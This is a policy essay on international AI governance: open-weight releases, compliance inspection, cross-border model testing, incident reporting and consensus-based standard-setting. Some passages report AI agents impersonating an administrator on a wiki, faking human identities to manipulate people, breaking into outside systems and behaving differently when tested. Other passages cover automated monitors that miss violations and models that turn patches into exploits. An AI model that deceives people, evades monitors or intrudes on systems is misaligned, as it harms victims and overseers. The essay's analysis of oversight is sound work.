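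Openness can also improve security. Z.ai released a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan software for flaws, and in August 2026 *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* suggested that the model could be a cheap way for companies to find hidden bugs. Scrutiny of the model itself works less well than scrutiny of open-source software. Outsiders can find a weakness in the weights, but they usually can't fix it by changing a few lines, and old copies stay in use. They also rarely know what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the accepted definition of open source requires.

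Openness supports China's argument about narrowing the digital divide. It also helps Chinese developers' business, because publishing their models lets them win foreign users even though they lack the chips to serve them all. But a September 2025 Chinese safety framework warned that flaws in open models spread to products built on them and that criminals can retrain such models. That concern, along with what Z.ai and Moonshot did this year, suggests that Beijing might accept narrow limits related to hacking or biology if they applied equally to American models.

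The European Union favours open models as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers, and its best-known AI developer, Mistral AI, publishes the weights of many of its models. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source developers do not cover models that pose systemic risk, but the Act has a gap for models modified after publication. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

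Developing countries have the strongest interest in copies that no foreign supplier can switch off. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 counts open AI models among "digital public goods", as long as they respect the law and "do no harm". A health ministry could also adapt its copy to local languages, but it would still need chips from abroad, and GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen. A delay would hurt the ministry much less than a ban, because it would be a few months further behind the frontier but would still own its copy. A forum that wants these countries' support should therefore ask for a delay instead of a ban wherever a delay would be enough.

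### The added-risk test

An open model that helps a criminal adds no risk if the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. Under the marginal-risk test, a regulator compares the harm it expects if a developer publishes a model with the harm it expects if the developer does not, taking into account the search engines, textbooks, closed models and open models already available. In a statement on open-source AI from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, international experts at a December 2024 workshop asked researchers to concentrate on this added risk. The test protects developers from restrictions based only on a model's ability to answer a dangerous question.

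There is now some evidence that these models can add to what attackers could already do. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before all users have received the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled attackers have long worked backwards from published repairs, but the model lets people with less skill do it, cheaply and perhaps before the update arrives.

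In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI started to materialise with a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. However, the number of disclosures can't show how much harm open release has added, because defenders also disclose flaws to get them repaired, and they can find those flaws with closed models.

The test has its own weakness, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model that scores no more than five points above the best public one. Ten releases could then raise the top score from 33 to 83 without a refusal. A forum could prevent this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date, and moving that date only when defenders had caught up.

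A fixed date creates a different problem, because once one developer has published a dangerous model, refusing permission to an equally capable rival protects almost nobody and punishes the more careful company. The regulator would need to treat the first model to reach a new level of danger much more strictly than later ones, and to identify it while its developer still held the only copy.

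## How compliance would be checked

A penalty deters nobody if breaches go undetected. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but these laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government appointed its first factory inspectors, four people to cover thousands of mills.

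The chance of a penalty, *p* in the earlier calculation of when a developer complies, is the product of three chances: that someone notices the breach, that the regulator can prove it, and that the regulator then acts. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, *p* is 0.2, which was too low for the $1.5 billion fine in that example to deter the developer. If better inspection raised the chance of noticing to 0.7, *p* would rise to 0.28, just high enough for the same fine to work.

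### Four things to check

Inspectors can examine a model's abilities, its safeguards, the developer's procedures, and events after release.

| Object | Evidence needed | What the evidence can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Results on hard tasks, from a version that does not refuse | The model can do something dangerous | Whether better tools or more time would bring out other abilities |
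| Safeguards | Attacks by skilled people on the version customers will use | How much effort those people needed to get round them | Whether somebody else will find a quicker way |
| Procedures | Logs, security settings, interviews with staff, visits | Whether the developer took a required precaution | Whether the precaution was enough |
| Events after release | Incident reports, records of use, complaints from victims | Something went wrong, and often why | How much went wrong without anyone noticing |

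A test of abilities can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is harmless. A model that breaks into a simulated company network has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too soon. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

Failing to break a safeguard in tests does little to prove that it cannot be broken. If testers make *n* random attempts of one kind and all fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less often than about 3 in *n*. After 3,000 failures the limit is one in 1,000, and lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million failures. Real attackers also look for a kind of attempt that nobody has tried, rather than choosing at random. A standard can therefore sensibly require that, say, ten skilled people fail to get round a safeguard in two weeks,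 but not that nobody ever gets round it.

Questions about procedures are easier to settle. Network logs, for example, should show whether a model was offline during a hacking test. Such checks are needed because developers do not always use the protections they have. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written research papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

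Events after release provide the most direct evidence, but only after the harm has occurred. This evidence is also incomplete, because a year with no reported incidents may mean that nothing happened or that nobody was looking.

### The British institute's letter

On 29 November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (reported in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (reported in The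 Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The directors were describing the lack of a guarantee, and models may still do what their developers want most of the time. Nobody can guarantee that a pilot or surgeon will always act as intended either, so airlines and hospitals check people's training, supervise them and investigate accidents. But a pilot's lapse affects one aircraft, while a model's flaw is in every copy, and millions of people may use those copies.

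Supervision is also under strain. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the letter, reports that about 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, and that an automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their work, of which people had read about 50. Even if those 50 were a random sample and all proved harmless, as many as 6 per cent of the flagged records, or 6,000, could still contain real breaches. Reading all 100,000 at an hour each would take 50 people a year, which is expensive but within a leading developer's means. A random sample of 1,000, if all proved harmless, would already lower the limit to 0.3 per cent.

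Having AI read the records is cheaper but less reliable. When AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records of another model's work, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. One possible explanation is that the reasoning contained plausible excuses, but the published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out. A standard that accepted automated monitoring would at least have to require developers to measure how often their monitors miss violations.

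A standard can require evidence and precautions, but no certifier can yet honestly say that a frontier model is safe. A certifier could say at most that named testers, with a stated amount of time and access, did not find a particular danger, and that the developer had taken the required precautions.

Other industries are regulated this way. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that they had identified the main hazards and controlled the risks. The regulator examines the safety case before the platform can operate. The method works only if somebody looks for faults in the argument. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed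 serious hazards, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A safety case for an AI model could miss hazards in the same way if the developer wrote it after fixing the release date.

### Why laboratories get different results

Two honest laboratories can test the same model and report very different scores. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of hacking task in one of every ten attempts on average. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10 per cent. Another that allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will report about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). A standard that set a threshold of 50 per cent would therefore also need to fix the number of attempts.

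Laboratories also differ in the software tools they give a model, the computing power they let it use, whether they switch off its safeguards, and whether a person or another model grades the answers. Small samples make the results more uncertain. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of AISI's simulated networks, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

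The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is trying to make test results more comparable. Nine governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded it with the European Commission in November 2024 as a network of national AI safety institutes. It took its present name a year later. China was not a founder. Members have run several joint tests, mainly to study testing methods.

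In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, answering faithfully from a given text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the way a host had optimised the model to run more cheaply. Two laboratories testing a model with the same name can therefore be testing slightly different versions of it.

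Singapore led a larger exercise that tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated requests that covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round refusals. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. People also checked the grades an AI model gave, and found that its reliability varied too. A safety certificate based on English tests would therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in Kiswahili or Telugu.

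A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a run has many steps, and an early accident, such as a tool failing to load, can decide the outcome. The participants said they were mainly examining testing methods, not comparing the models' capabilities.

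These exercises show that institutes in different countries can run the same test and learn why their results differ, but they have not produced a pass mark that a regulator could use. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models when the institutes met in July 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

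Some people in China also want common methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, calls for coordinated evaluations whose evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Its contributors included experts from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The report does not represent any government's position, but it suggests that the two sides may find it easier to discuss measurement than limits on what developers can release.

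A forum could also check how well the institutes test models. The World Anti-Doping Agency sends its accredited laboratories samples whose contents it already knows, some disguised as ordinary samples from athletes, and can suspend a laboratory that gets them wrong. A forum could likewise send every institute a copy of the same model, trained to have a hidden ability, and see which institutes found it. This would show whose results deserved trust, though it would not make weak tests stronger.

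### Who lets the testers in

The joint language tests used open-weight models, which anyone can examine without asking the developer. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation and, as Britain discovered this autumn, the consent of the developer's government.

The arrangement worked well at first. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers benefit too, because expert testers find faults that the companies can fix before customers encounter them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but depends on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share their models.

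*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian account based on British and American reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

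Washington dropped the request on 11 October, a little over two weeks after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. But the change allows American companies to cooperate without requiring them to.

The American request was partly reasonable. An unreleased model that is very good at hacking is a valuable secret, and every additional tester is another place from which it might leak. A government may also want to know what its own companies have built before another government does. These are good reasons for the United States to test first, but not for keeping Britain out altogether. A forum could give the home government a fixed head start of, say, ten days.

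The forum could also let each company's home country test its models and share the results. The United States and the European Union already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories instead of both inspecting the same plant. Each side first spent years assessing the other's inspectors. For AI, this would require comparable tests and home governments willing to report bad news about their own leading companies.

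Giving outside testers access before release may still be too late. Companies now use their most capable models internally for months before those testers see them, according to ai-monitor. Several of this year's break-ins came from models at that stage. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing such risks. He has offered AISI's help, but companies do not have to accept it.

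*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or stop a release and the lack of controls on internal use. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A British law would help, but most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access for testers a condition of selling in Britain, and this would have more force if many countries imposed the same condition together. They would also have to accept one another's tests.

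The kind of access also matters. Evaluators with only customer access can study a model's safeguards, but they need a version without refusals to measure its abilities. To check procedures, they need logs and permission to talk to staff. A developer could truthfully say it had given evaluators access while withholding everything they needed to judge whether it had followed its own rules.

### Redactions, trade secrets and payment

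Even evaluators with full access may not be free to publish what they find. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates models, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on standard tests had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

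Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how to speed up AI research would help a rival considerably and might make the race more dangerous. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in the report's contents, and Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. This doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, but readers cannot check it and have to take METR's word for it, and METR could publish only what its client allowed.

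Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict since the 1990s. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to a banned weapon. A forum could apply the same rule to AI developers. A company could keep a training method out of the published report, but the evaluators would show the full version to a national regulator. They would also state publicly what kind of evidence was left out and whether it supported their conclusion.

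Trade secrets can also leak through evaluators, who may later work for a competitor. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the company's premises or on computers that block file copying. A forum could require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, but skilled people are scarce and some would turn down the job on those terms.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that who pays auditors affects what they report. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers then assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat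 some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so their main result does not show how much each change contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's behaviour. Still, a forum could copy the whole arrangement. Developers would pay into a fund, the fund would choose the evaluators, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests.

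Public funding removes the developer's control over the fee, but not every conflict of interest. The British government has committed another £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools and hospitals. AISI therefore doesn't need developers' money, but it does need access to their next models, and an institute that depends on goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would make it more independent than a bigger budget would.

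### Reporting incidents

Most countries have no settled way to learn about AI incidents. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. After the attack on Hugging Face, British ministers were asked in a letter on the UK Parliament's website what reporting requirements applied to such cases and whether they were adequate.

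The rules that do exist differ in what they cover and how quickly they require a report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
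| California's law on frontier models | Critical incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Serious attacks on essential services and some of their suppliers | Regulators and the national cyber agency | 24 hours |

The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted as a loss of control under California's definition. The British bill puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an attack, not on the developer whose agent carried it out, so a victim would not report an attack it hadn't noticed. The European code comes closest to what is needed, although its reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

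A better trigger for reporting would be what the model did, regardless of the damage. Earlier this year, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. Some of them imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before it told the public. The damage was minor, but the incident was an early sign that agents would work together and impersonate people to complete a task. Developers could be required to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, evades a control, or deceives someone outside the company to achieve a goal.

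The duty should cover evaluators as well as developers. During one of AISI's own security tests, agents created false human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. The institute published an account of the incident.

Such a broad trigger would produce many reports. If developers had 20,000 incidents a year and an official needed two hours for each, the work would require about 20 full-time staff. A forum could reduce this work by asking for immediate reports only when a model had reached someone else's system, and for a quarterly summary of all other incidents.

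The victim and the authority in the victim's country should hear about an incident first, and the forum's register shortly after. Only the victim can fix the vulnerability and check what is missing. Reporting requires a suitable contact, which OpenAI did not find when it wrote to a public inbox in Australia. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires each member country to keep a 24-hour contact point for requests about computer crime. Governments could make the same office responsible for AI incidents.

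Within 24 hours of discovering a break-in by its model, a developer can send a short report saying which system the model entered and when, even if it does not yet know why. It could send a full explanation after 30 days. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives developers a reason not to look for break-ins. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, so a 24-hour rule would not have produced an earlier warning. The duty to report therefore has to come with a duty to keep logs and review them within a fixed time.

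Publishing a report immediately could show other attackers an unrepaired security flaw. Keeping it secret permanently would prevent other developers from learning from it and the public from judging the company. The usual compromise in computer security is to publish after the repair or after a fixed period, often 90 days, whichever comes first. The register that the 420 scientists proposed would also become public eventually. However, a channel between rival governments, such as the one the United States and China have agreed on, may work only if its messages stay confidential.

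Developers will report less if every report becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The United States partly addressed this problem in aviation in 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and controllers. NASA removes the names before it publishes anything, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A forum could offer AI developers similar terms for near misses, but leave them fully liable for break-ins to other people's computers and for anything they tried to hide.

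## How seeking consensus weakens standards, and ways round it

Before a common incident register could work, governments would have to agree on its deadlines, triggers and legal protections. A government that dislikes one of these terms can refuse to sign unless the others weaken it. A forum that wants everyone to sign may therefore end up with a standard that binds most of the relevant countries and companies but requires little beyond what they would do anyway.

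### What consensus means

Standards bodies use the word "consensus" less strictly than diplomats do. In a diplomatic negotiation, it usually means that no participant maintains an objection, so a single country can block a text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as general agreement, with no important interest still opposed on a point of substance after an effort to reconcile everyone's views. ISO adds that this need not mean unanimity. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, it takes eight to block a draft.

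ISO can adopt a standard over some members' objections because its standards are voluntary, and a country that loses the vote need not use the result. Governments are warier of votes on rules that will bind them. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, cite a count of the decision rules in international environmental agreements. Unanimity or consensus accounted for 47 per cent of the rules on paper but 79 per cent of those in practice, which suggests that diplomats often seek everyone's agreement even when a treaty lets them vote.

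### Why the least willing country sets the level

In 1980, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this problem as the "law of the least ambitious program". Under this law, if a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The Carolina Principles, which every G20 member backed, fit this pattern because they allow new AI rules but don't require any.

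The law holds only under two conditions, so there are two ways around it. Other countries can offer the reluctant one something unrelated, such as money or a trade concession, so that it no longer judges the measure only on its merits. Underdal also noted in 1998 that a country has a veto only if the agreement cannot work without that country. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect without the United States.

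A weak standard can easily look successful. In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states usually keep their treaties even though other states rarely punish breaches. They concluded that advice, technical help and openness work better than penalties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered that compliance may be high because most treaties require so little. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes than a neighbouring district's and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

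They also gave an example in which two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement. If each country threatens to answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs, they can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. For AI, this implies that a forum would need heavier penalties to delay a profitable release than to make developers publish a safety framework.

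The historical evidence is mixed. The 1979 arms treaty SALT II let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, so it was easy to comply with. But a 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles without any formal penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues doubt that this counts as deep cooperation, because the Soviet system that had built the missiles no longer existed by the time they wrote. That reason is unconvincing, since the Soviet government signed the treaty four years before the country broke up.

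The history of trade disputes supports their argument better. Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed on deeper trade rules and founded the World Trade Organization, they reversed the procedure, so that a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States later blocked appointments until the Appellate Body could no longer work. An AI forum that removed vetoes over standards would also have to watch for vetoes over its budget and appointments.

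Downs and colleagues argued in later work that admitting more members tends to make an agreement shallower. The political scientist Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that this happens only if every member has to follow the same rule. If members can have different obligations, a reluctant country can join with weaker ones without weakening anyone else's.

### Five countries and one standard

Suppose that five countries supply all the world's language models, and that each will accept a standard only up to a certain strictness.

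| Country | Share of models supplied | Strictest standard it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 3 |
| C | 15% | 6 |
| D | 10% | 8 |
| E | 5% | 9 |

A simple score for an agreement is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of models it covers. If all five countries must accept the same standard, it can be no stricter than A's limit of 2, so the score is 2 × 100 = 200. C, D and E could agree on a standard of 6 by themselves, but they supply only 30 per cent of models, so their agreement would score 6 × 30 = 180, slightly less than the weaker universal standard.

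This changes if C, D and E also apply their rule to foreign models sold in their markets. If half of A's and B's supply goes there, coverage rises from 30 to 65 per cent and the score rises to 390. Even if only 5 per cent of A's and B's supply had to meet the rule, the three countries would score slightly higher than the universal agreement. Gilligan's solution, in which each country accepts as much as it can, scores 385.

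But a lax standard may be useless, for example if its test is so easy that every dangerous model passes. The last column below counts only standards with a strictness of 5 or more.

| Agreement | Strictness | Coverage | Score | Score if only 5 or more prevents harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | 2 | 100% | 200 | 0 |
| C, D and E alone | 6 | 30% | 180 | 180 |
| Each country at its own limit | 2 to 9 | 100% | 385 | 215 |
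| C, D and E, including foreign models in their markets | 6 | 65% | 390 | 390 |

The universal agreement now achieves nothing, even though every country has signed it and compliance would probably be excellent. Giving each country different duties is also much less appealing, because the countries with the lightest duties supply most of the models.

The score overstates the effectiveness of the club of C, D and E in some cases. It is a reasonable guide for accidents in ordinary businesses, where covering 65 per cent of models should prevent a good share of the harm. A criminal, however, can look for a model among the other 35 per cent. Developers in A and B could also keep selling a lax version elsewhere, and models that they use internally or publish may never go through the club's markets.

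The universal agreement may be worth even less than its score suggests. If A would have set a standard of 2 without any agreement, and the others would have set one at least as high, the agreement's score of 200 counts only what they would have done anyway.

### The Paris Declaration as a test

The least willing governments did not sign the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, so it shows how much a more willing group could agree on. According to the Dutch government's list, the signatory states were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

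*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Dutch list also omits Amazon and xAI, as well as Australia, Germany and Singapore, which had signed the Call for Control.

Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and says the text remains open to new endorsements. It describes a consensus that results are urgently needed on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification. The difference matters little, because the commitments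 that follow in the Dutch text don't mention verification again.

The table goes through those commitments, with the words that decide how much each one requires.

| Subject | Key wording | Could an inspector find a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation | "committed to establishing" | Hardly, because there is no deadline |
| Publishing test results in a standard format | "agree to publish" findings that are "non-sensitive" | Only in part, because the text does not say who decides what is sensitive |
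| Following national safety standards | "strict compliance" | Yes, in countries that have such standards |
| Disclosing abilities and known risks | "commit to disclose" | In part, but the text names no recipient or date |
| Independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | No |
| A way to shut models down | "commit to implement", for operations "within their control" | Yes, by asking for a demonstration |
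| Removal of safeguards | "acknowledge the risk" | No |
| Internal governance | "committed to working on" a clear structure | Hardly |
| Liability for large-scale and cross-border damage | "recognize the need" | No |
| Sharing incident reports | "recognize the value of strengthening" existing arrangements | No |
| Channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" | Yes, because a government either has one or does not |

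The declaration's duties to build a shutdown mechanism and to protect whistleblowers are definite and useful. On incidents, the signatories call results urgent but promise only to recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

Leaving out the United States and China was therefore not enough to produce a strict text. Underdal's law still explains much of the result, because the companies also signed the declaration, and it could not commit them to anything they refused to sign. The second qualifier in the clause on independent evaluation is that support should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Downs and colleagues measure depth by how far an agreement changes what its members do, and a promise to stay consistent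 with existing practice need not change anything. But the governments were also vague about their own duties, such as liability. Without earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies bargained the text down or the hosts never asked for more.

A weaker text also doesn't always attract more signatures. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, dozens of countries signed a statement calling for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as DW (2025) reported. China supported it, but Britain and the United States refused to sign. Vice President Vance objected to regulation, while Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. Its spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to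 AI*. In the five-country example, a lower standard never drives anyone away, but real governments also refuse texts they consider pointless.

### What consensus is good for

In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), CeSIA also criticised the weak final text of the next summit, in India. It called for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, so that countries could set common red lines and check that everyone respected them, and argued that companies and governments will abandon or ignore voluntary principles. Yet some strict agreements grew out of weak ones, and a forum might have good reasons to start with a text that everyone can sign.

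One reason is legitimacy, since a government that helped write a standard can less easily dismiss it as foreign interference. Open membership would also help the standard count as international under WTO rules.

Wide membership also brings in information, which can change what countries want. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution that required no specific cuts but supported a network of monitoring stations. These helped scientists work out how much of each country's sulphur fell on its neighbours. West Germany had resisted limits, but changed its position in 1982 amid alarm about its own dying forests. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, though Britain and the United States stayed out. The monitoring gave governments figures to negotiate with, although it did not cause the change by itself. An AI incident register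 with many members could do the same, particularly if a reluctant government learned from it how often AI agents had broken into its own hospitals and ministries.

Modest targets may also achieve more in total than ambitious ones. In *Modesty may pay*, Finus and Maus modelled environmental treaties and found that modest targets can attract more members and produce a more successful treaty, though not the best possible outcome. This works if every small reduction in harm is worth having, as with many pollutants, but not if a standard has to reach a certain strictness before it prevents any harm, as in the last column of the five-country example. A modest duty to report AI incidents may therefore still be worthwhile, because each extra report can help someone, but a test of whether a model can design a pathogen gives almost no protection if dangerous models can pass it.

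Consensus can also make a rule hard to remove. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could veto their removal, just as any could have vetoed their adoption. Hovi and Sprinz use this case to show that the outcome depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If the old rule stays in force, the country that likes it best has the advantage, whether the rule is strict or lax.

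A good duty that an AI forum adopted by consensus could therefore survive a change of government in Washington, as long as the United States stayed in the forum. But a bad test would be just as hard to replace. If tests had expiry dates, the least willing member would get a new veto each time one lapsed. To avoid this, the forum could let tests expire but keep the duty to test, with each national regulator choosing its own method until members agreed on a new one.

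### Going ahead without everyone

Countries that cannot persuade a reluctant government can make an agreement without it. In May 1996, negotiators working by consensus agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing countries to write a ban, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not. Most of the world gave up landmines, but a ban that leaves out a dangerous neighbour may not last. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Members of an AI agreement might likewise abandon it if they thought a rival outside it was gaining a military advantage.

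Unlike a treaty of this kind, a club reserves some benefit for members, such as market access that depends on country certification, which gives outsiders a reason to join. Countries could also act separately. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI companies and bar from its market those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Acting separately requires no consensus, but countries give up the bargaining power of a group, and a developer would have more work getting five different licences than passing one common test.

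Countries may hesitate to join a club that could turn out to be tiny. A minimum-participation clause reassures them by delaying a treaty's entry into force until enough others have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001. Russia, with about 17 per cent, could then decide whether it took effect. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for its entry into the WTO.

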